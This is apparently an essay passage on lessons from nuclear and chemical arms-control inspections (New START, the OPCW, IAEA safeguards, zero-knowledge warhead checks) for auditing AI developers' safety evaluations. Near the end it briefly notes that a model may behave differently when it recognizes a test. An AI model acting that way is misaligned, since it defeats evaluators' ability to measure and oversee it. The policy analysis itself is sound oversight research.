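| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | Any member state, which can name an undeclared site | The inspectors, with access managed by the state | At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country |
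| Standard nuclear safeguards | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), normally from declared sites | The inspectors, at agreed points | Usually between a day and a week |
| Nuclear safeguards with the Additional Protocol | The IAEA, including any building on a declared nuclear site | The inspectors, with access managed by the state | 24 hours, or as little as two if they are already on the site |

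### New START and the choice of missile

New START was a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers.

New START also set one set of rules for counting warheads. Under the earlier Moscow Treaty of 2002, each government used its own method to decide which of its warheads counted, much as AI developers now decide how to count refusals. New START required each side to declare how many warheads each missile actually carried. Satellites can't see inside a missile's nose cone, so inspectors had to check these numbers on site.

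The US government explained the procedure to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. An inspection of a missile base went roughly as follows:

1. The inspecting side announced that a team was coming, but not which base it would visit.
2. Within four hours of landing, the team leader normally named the base.
3. Within another hour, the base had to restrict the movement of missiles and of anything large enough to hide one.
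4. The host had 24 hours from the naming of the base to get the team there. Its escorts then handed over a written statement of how many warheads each missile at the base carried.
5. The team leader picked one missile, and the inspectors counted its warheads.

The host had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open, as in a random draw from a register of runs.

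The treaty also dealt with hosts that might empty a base before the inspectors arrived. If fewer than half of a base's land-based missiles were there, the team could pick another site or go home without using up one of its annual inspections. The threshold was 30% for submarine missiles and 70% for bombers. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule for a developer that says most of the checkpoints in its register are unavailable.

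Each side could make ten visits a year to operating bases and eight to other places, such as storage sites, test ranges and bases the other side said it had closed. Up to two bases a year could receive a second visit, which gave the host some reason to keep complying after an inspection.

If one side had secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, one random pick would have a 10% chance of finding an overloaded missile. Ten picks in a year, all at missile bases with the same share of overloaded missiles, would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. A secret missile left off the lists would never be picked, so the treaty needed other ways to check that the lists were complete. Missiles had unique identifiers, and each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory, which helped the other side track it by satellite.

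### When Russia stopped the inspections

Both countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after about 300 visits in nine years. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused.

Russia at first relied on an exemption in the treaty that let a state temporarily close a site to inspectors in exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster. The two sides had agreed that this should be rare. In August 2022, Russia applied the exemption to all its sites at once, arguing that sanctions and visa restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. President Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023. NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, notes that Russia promised to stay within the main limits but stopped providing information about its forces. In response, the United States withheld some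 of its own information.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the main limits for another year, and the United States did not respond (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). Neither country now has a legally binding limit on its deployed strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). A few days after the expiry, Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). The Trump administration wanted new talks that included China (Arms Control Association, 2026, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

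A promise to keep to the limits doesn't restore the right to open a missile. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an Axios report that the two sides might keep observing the limits informally, but the Axios report didn't say whether they would allow verification. UNIDIR's proposal for random satellite checks of silos doesn't need a treaty partner, but the checks can show only that silos are empty, and can't count the warheads on a missile.

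### Chemical plants drawn by lot

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in 193 countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, has to monitor thousands of ordinary factories that could be adapted to make chemical weapons. These include "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that aren't on the treaty's lists of dangerous substances. A plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals a year is generally open to inspection.

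The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the OPCW to choose at random which plants it visits, so neither a plant's operator nor its government decides. The choice is weighted by a fair spread between countries, what the OPCW knows about each plant, and proposals from member states. The members never agreed how their proposals should work, so the OPCW left the proposals out of the method it adopted for 2012.

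The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) describes that method. Each plant gets a score for its relevance to chemical weapons. The score depends on the plant's size and type of product, and it rises if the plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which many nerve and blister agents contain. The OPCW divides each country's uninspected plants into three equal groups by score. Of its first-time visits, 85% go to plants drawn from the top group, 10% to the middle and 5% to the bottom. On average, a plant in the top group is therefore 17 times as likely to get a visit as one in the bottom group, but every uninspected plant has some chance of a visit. The OPCW describes this as a balance between targeting and deterrence. It also sets aside some visits for plants it has already inspected, 5% of the total between 2005 and 2011,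 so that a plant that passes one inspection may still face another.

The weights also reflect diplomacy. Half of a plant's chance of selection in each draw depends on its country, which gets one point plus half the square root of the number of its plants in that group. A country with four plants gets 2 points and a country with 100 gets 6. On this half of the formula, a plant in the country with four is about eight times as likely to be drawn. If violations were equally likely everywhere, an inspectorate that only wanted to find them would have no reason to favor countries with few plants.

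The annex also limits these routine inspections to two a year at any one plant. Each country's annual limit is three plus 5% of its declared plants of this kind and one related kind, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 40 such plants could receive five inspections a year. The limit reaches 20 at 340 plants, so in a country with 1,000, at most 2% could be inspected in a year.

The inspectors have limited rights at the plant. They must give 120 hours' notice, can normally stay only 24 hours, and can see records only if the government agrees that it would help. Those five days might be enough to clean up some evidence, although chemical traces can be hard to remove.

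The main weakness is that the draw depends on a list built from countries' own declarations. The OPCW warns that late declarations can leave plants out of the draw, and that inaccurate ones can send inspectors to irrelevant or ineligible plants. A secret weapons factory would presumably not be on the list, and the Convention has a different procedure for such sites.

### The inspection nobody has requested

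In a challenge inspection, one member state names a site in another and asks the OPCW to inspect it. The site doesn't have to be declared, and the accused state can't refuse. The request goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to block it within 12 hours. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains part of this rule. The council has 41 members, so the accused state would need 31 votes to block an inspection.

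Such a site may contain military or commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the Convention provides for managed access. The state may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose. If the state refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

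Managed access lets a state hide details but, unlike a right to redact, still requires it to show whether it is complying. An AI developer under such a rule could withhold a hazardous prompt, but it would have to show by other means what the test found. It might let an official with a security clearance read the prompt on site, or run the test again while the official watched.

No state has requested a challenge inspection, even though the rules favor the state that asks. In the Convention's early years, the United States accused Iran of breaking it but never requested an inspection. Several reasons seem plausible. A government that names a site may reveal what its spies know and how they know it. The accused state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them in, and it might hide the evidence in that time, though the inspectors watch the exits. If the inspectors find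 nothing, the accused state will claim that it has been cleared, and it might respond with a request of its own. Governments also have less confrontational options, such as private consultations.

Syria would have been an obvious case for a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses using the procedure there for the first time, and opens with the 2018 attack on the town of Douma, which killed about 43 people. The OPCW had instead created special missions, one to investigate reported attacks and another to resolve gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. In the foreword to *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance in the Regime Prohibiting Chemical Weapons* (Trapp and Tang, 2021), former OPCW head Ahmet Üzümcü acknowledges that the Convention didn't specifically foresee these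 missions, but says they fit its purpose.

The unused procedure may still deter some violations, but nobody can measure how many. Its lack of use also suggests that AI regulators may hesitate to use a power reserved for suspected violations, because using it amounts to an accusation. The EU's AI Office can run its own evaluation only on limited grounds, so a developer might see any such evaluation as a sign of suspicion. Selecting developers by lot would give them less reason to see it that way.

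### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing seriously wrong. Like other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, Iraq had agreed to declare all its nuclear material and let the agency check that none was missing. In practice, the inspectors went to the sites Iraq declared and looked at agreed points within them.

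Meanwhile Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors visited, in buildings they had no routine right to enter. Other work was at sites Iraq hadn't declared. The inspections were designed to check whether the declared material was still there, and they mostly did so, but they provided little evidence about whether Iraq had declared everything.

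Checking known material on a predictable schedule had limits too. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the plan.

The IAEA already had the power to ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular place. In North Korea, chemical analysis suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and US satellite images pointed to two suspected waste sites. In 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had good evidence that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, but it couldn't make the country open the sites.

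The IAEA's members approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, largely in response to Iraq. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including research that involves no nuclear material, uranium mines, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit any place on a declared nuclear site to check for undeclared activity. In some circumstances, they can also take environmental samples at places the country hasn't listed. Traces of uranium or plutonium in these samples can reveal unrecorded work.

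The Additional Protocol limits where and when inspectors can go, and it includes managed access to protect commercial and security secrets. It is voluntary. About 140 countries have brought it into force. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in February 2021.

An AI regulator that checks only the runs in a developer's register is in a similar position to the inspectors at Tuwaitha. It could find every listed score correct and not know about a test run elsewhere in the company. Job logs and cloud bills are a rough equivalent of environmental sampling, but a company may be able to delete its own logs, while uranium particles are hard to remove from a building.

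### The right to choose, tested in Iraq

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers in Iraq than any ordinary treaty provides. Iraq had to declare its banned weapons, and a new UN commission could name additional sites to inspect. The IAEA handled the nuclear sites with the commission's help.

The right to name a site did not guarantee inspectors quick entry. In June 1991, Iraqi officials delayed a team at one military site and then kept it out of another, near Fallujah, as trucks drove away with enrichment equipment. The inspectors photographed the trucks while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That September, Iraq held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give back documents about the nuclear programme.

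By the mid-1990s, Iraq was claiming that some sites were too sensitive for normal inspections, and in 1996 the UN commission agreed that only four inspectors would enter such places at first. Iraq later tried to keep inspectors out of presidential compounds. A deal in February 1998 opened eight of them, provided that senior diplomats went along. Cooperation broke down later that year, the inspectors left in December, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

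Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after the Security Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access, including to the presidential compounds. They visited hundreds of sites over the next few months, mostly without warning and usually without delay. The threat of invasion probably did more to secure this access than the wording of the new resolution, since the 1991 rules had already been strong.

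Inspectors could choose sites freely but still couldn't settle whether Iraq had banned weapons. They found no active nuclear weapons programme and no large stocks of chemical or biological weapons. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its old weapons in 1991 without keeping good enough records to prove it. The United States and its allies treated the gaps in the records as a sign of concealment and invaded in March 2003. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles.

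According to economic theory, inspectors should assume the worst about missing evidence when the other side could easily have supplied it. But by 2002, Iraq couldn't supply all the evidence, even where its account was true. An AI developer could end up in the same position by deleting test records before anyone asks for them, so regulators have another reason to specify early which records developers must keep.

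### Measuring a secret object

Future treaties might limit warheads in storage as well as those on missiles. Inspectors would then need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, perhaps before the host country dismantles it. The obvious way is to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement could reveal how to build a warhead.

One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. Deciding who supplies it is difficult, because the inspectors might worry that a host-built instrument always shows green, while the host might worry that an inspector-built one secretly records the warhead's design. The inspectors can't resolve this by taking the instrument away to examine after the measurement, because it may then contain secrets, so the host won't let it leave.

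Random choice can resolve this. The two sides agree on a design, and the host builds ten supposedly identical instruments. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged one, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use it and a 90% chance that they take it home, where they may find the alteration. If the host rigged two or more, the inspectors will take at least one home. The host's secrets stay safe because the nine instruments never came near the warhead.

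The calculation assumes that inspectors would recognize a rigged instrument when they took it apart, which is difficult with complicated electronics. It also assumes that the host can't turn on a hidden feature remotely after the choice. Proposals therefore often favor simple components.

The same method could work for the computer used to test an AI model. A developer might not want the regulator's machine near its weights, and the regulator might not trust the developer's machine. They could pick one machine at random from an identical batch to run the test and examine the rest.

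### Proving that two warheads match

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, go further and propose a measurement that never records the secret. They explain the idea with marbles.

Suppose the host wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing that the number is 40. It prepares two covered buckets with 60 marbles in each. The inspector decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets and finds 100 in each. The inspector now has some evidence that the cups matched but doesn't know how many marbles each cup held.

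If the cups held 40 and 30, a cheating host would have to prepare buckets with 60 and 70 and hope that the inspector paired them the right way. Half the time, the totals would come out as 110 and 90, and the inspector would catch the mismatch. The two sides can repeat the game with new buckets and a new random choice:

| Rounds | Chance that a cheating host escapes every time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
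| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

In the warhead version, neutrons pass through the object to an array of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern of counts forms an image, which would normally be secret. But before the test, the host loads each detector with the complement of the count it expects, as with the marbles in the buckets. When the object is genuine, the preloaded and measured counts add up to the same total everywhere, and the inspector sees a blank image. The inspector decides at random which preloaded detectors to use with which object, so the host can't safely prepare a special set for a fake.

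Random noise could still reveal something about the object, because high neutron counts normally vary more than low ones. The protocol therefore adds the right amount of noise to the preloaded counts too, so that the total varies by the same amount at every detector, whatever the object's shape.

If the objects don't match, the difference shows up as an image, which may reveal part of the design. A host that cheats therefore risks exposing its secrets as well as its fraud. The host reveals nothing if it is honest and makes no mistakes.

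Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico (2016) demonstrated the method in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They compared small arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, using detectors in which neutrons create bubbles that people can count without electronics. The image revealed differences between arrangements but showed nothing useful when they matched. The experiment showed that the physics works on simple objects, but it didn't use a warhead, and a real system would also have to distinguish materials that affect the neutron beam in similar ways.

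The protocol proves only that two objects match, so a host could pass with a whole row of identical fakes. The inspectors therefore need at least one object they believe is a genuine warhead. Glaser and colleagues suggest taking it from a randomly chosen missile on active duty. A country is unlikely to risk its own defence by putting fakes on many of its missiles. The protocol's cryptography and physics do not remove the need for someone other than the host to pick the missile.

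AI regulators mostly don't have the problem that matching solves, because they can compare two sets of weights by their hashes, which don't reveal the weights either. The protocol could inspire ways to compare secret test results, but it wouldn't reveal how many tests a developer had run before offering one for comparison.

### Where the analogy breaks down

New START covered hundreds of missiles per side, each slow to build and hard to hide. An AI developer can start dozens of evaluation runs in an afternoon and leave little trace outside its own computers. Inspectors can stop missiles from moving at a base, but an hour's warning would give a developer far too much time with its computer files, which it can change in seconds unless it has already committed to their contents.

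States can use satellites to check arms control declarations from outside. Satellite images can show a new missile base, and the state being checked can't easily prevent this. They can also show a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are running a hacking test or serving customers. Substitutes for satellite images, such as chip logs and whistleblowers, depend much more on access to the company or on people who work there.

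Inspectors can count a missile's warheads again a year later just as reliably, and the host gains little from having watched the first count. A held-out AI test, however, may lose much of its value the first time a developer sees it. A warhead count is also clearer than a test score. A missile carries the same number of warheads whether or not it is under inspection, but a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and its score depends on how testers elicit its capabilities.

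States negotiate inspection rules as equals. New START gave both sides the same quota, and when Russia stopped inspections on its territory, it lost its chance to inspect US bases. The caps and long notice periods in the Chemical Weapons Convention come from similar bargains. A regulator with legal powers doesn't have to copy them, because it can set its own sample size and fine a developer that refuses, while a state can refuse and accept the diplomatic consequences. Government testers that rely on voluntary agreements, such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, are in some ways weaker than treaty inspectors. They have no legal right of access, and a developer that refuses them doesn't lose inspection rights of its own.

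If governments agree to limit AI internationally, the bargaining problem will return. Mauricio Baker, who later led the proposal for six layers of checks, studied the nuclear record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed successfully. That preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing secrets. He also recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly when governments see the need.

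Baker's optimism mainly concerns AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors could count and track somewhat like missiles. That optimism doesn't transfer easily to a small evaluation that runs on one chip for eight minutes. His advice to start early applies better. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and after a similar delay inspectors couldn't examine tests that developers had never recorded.
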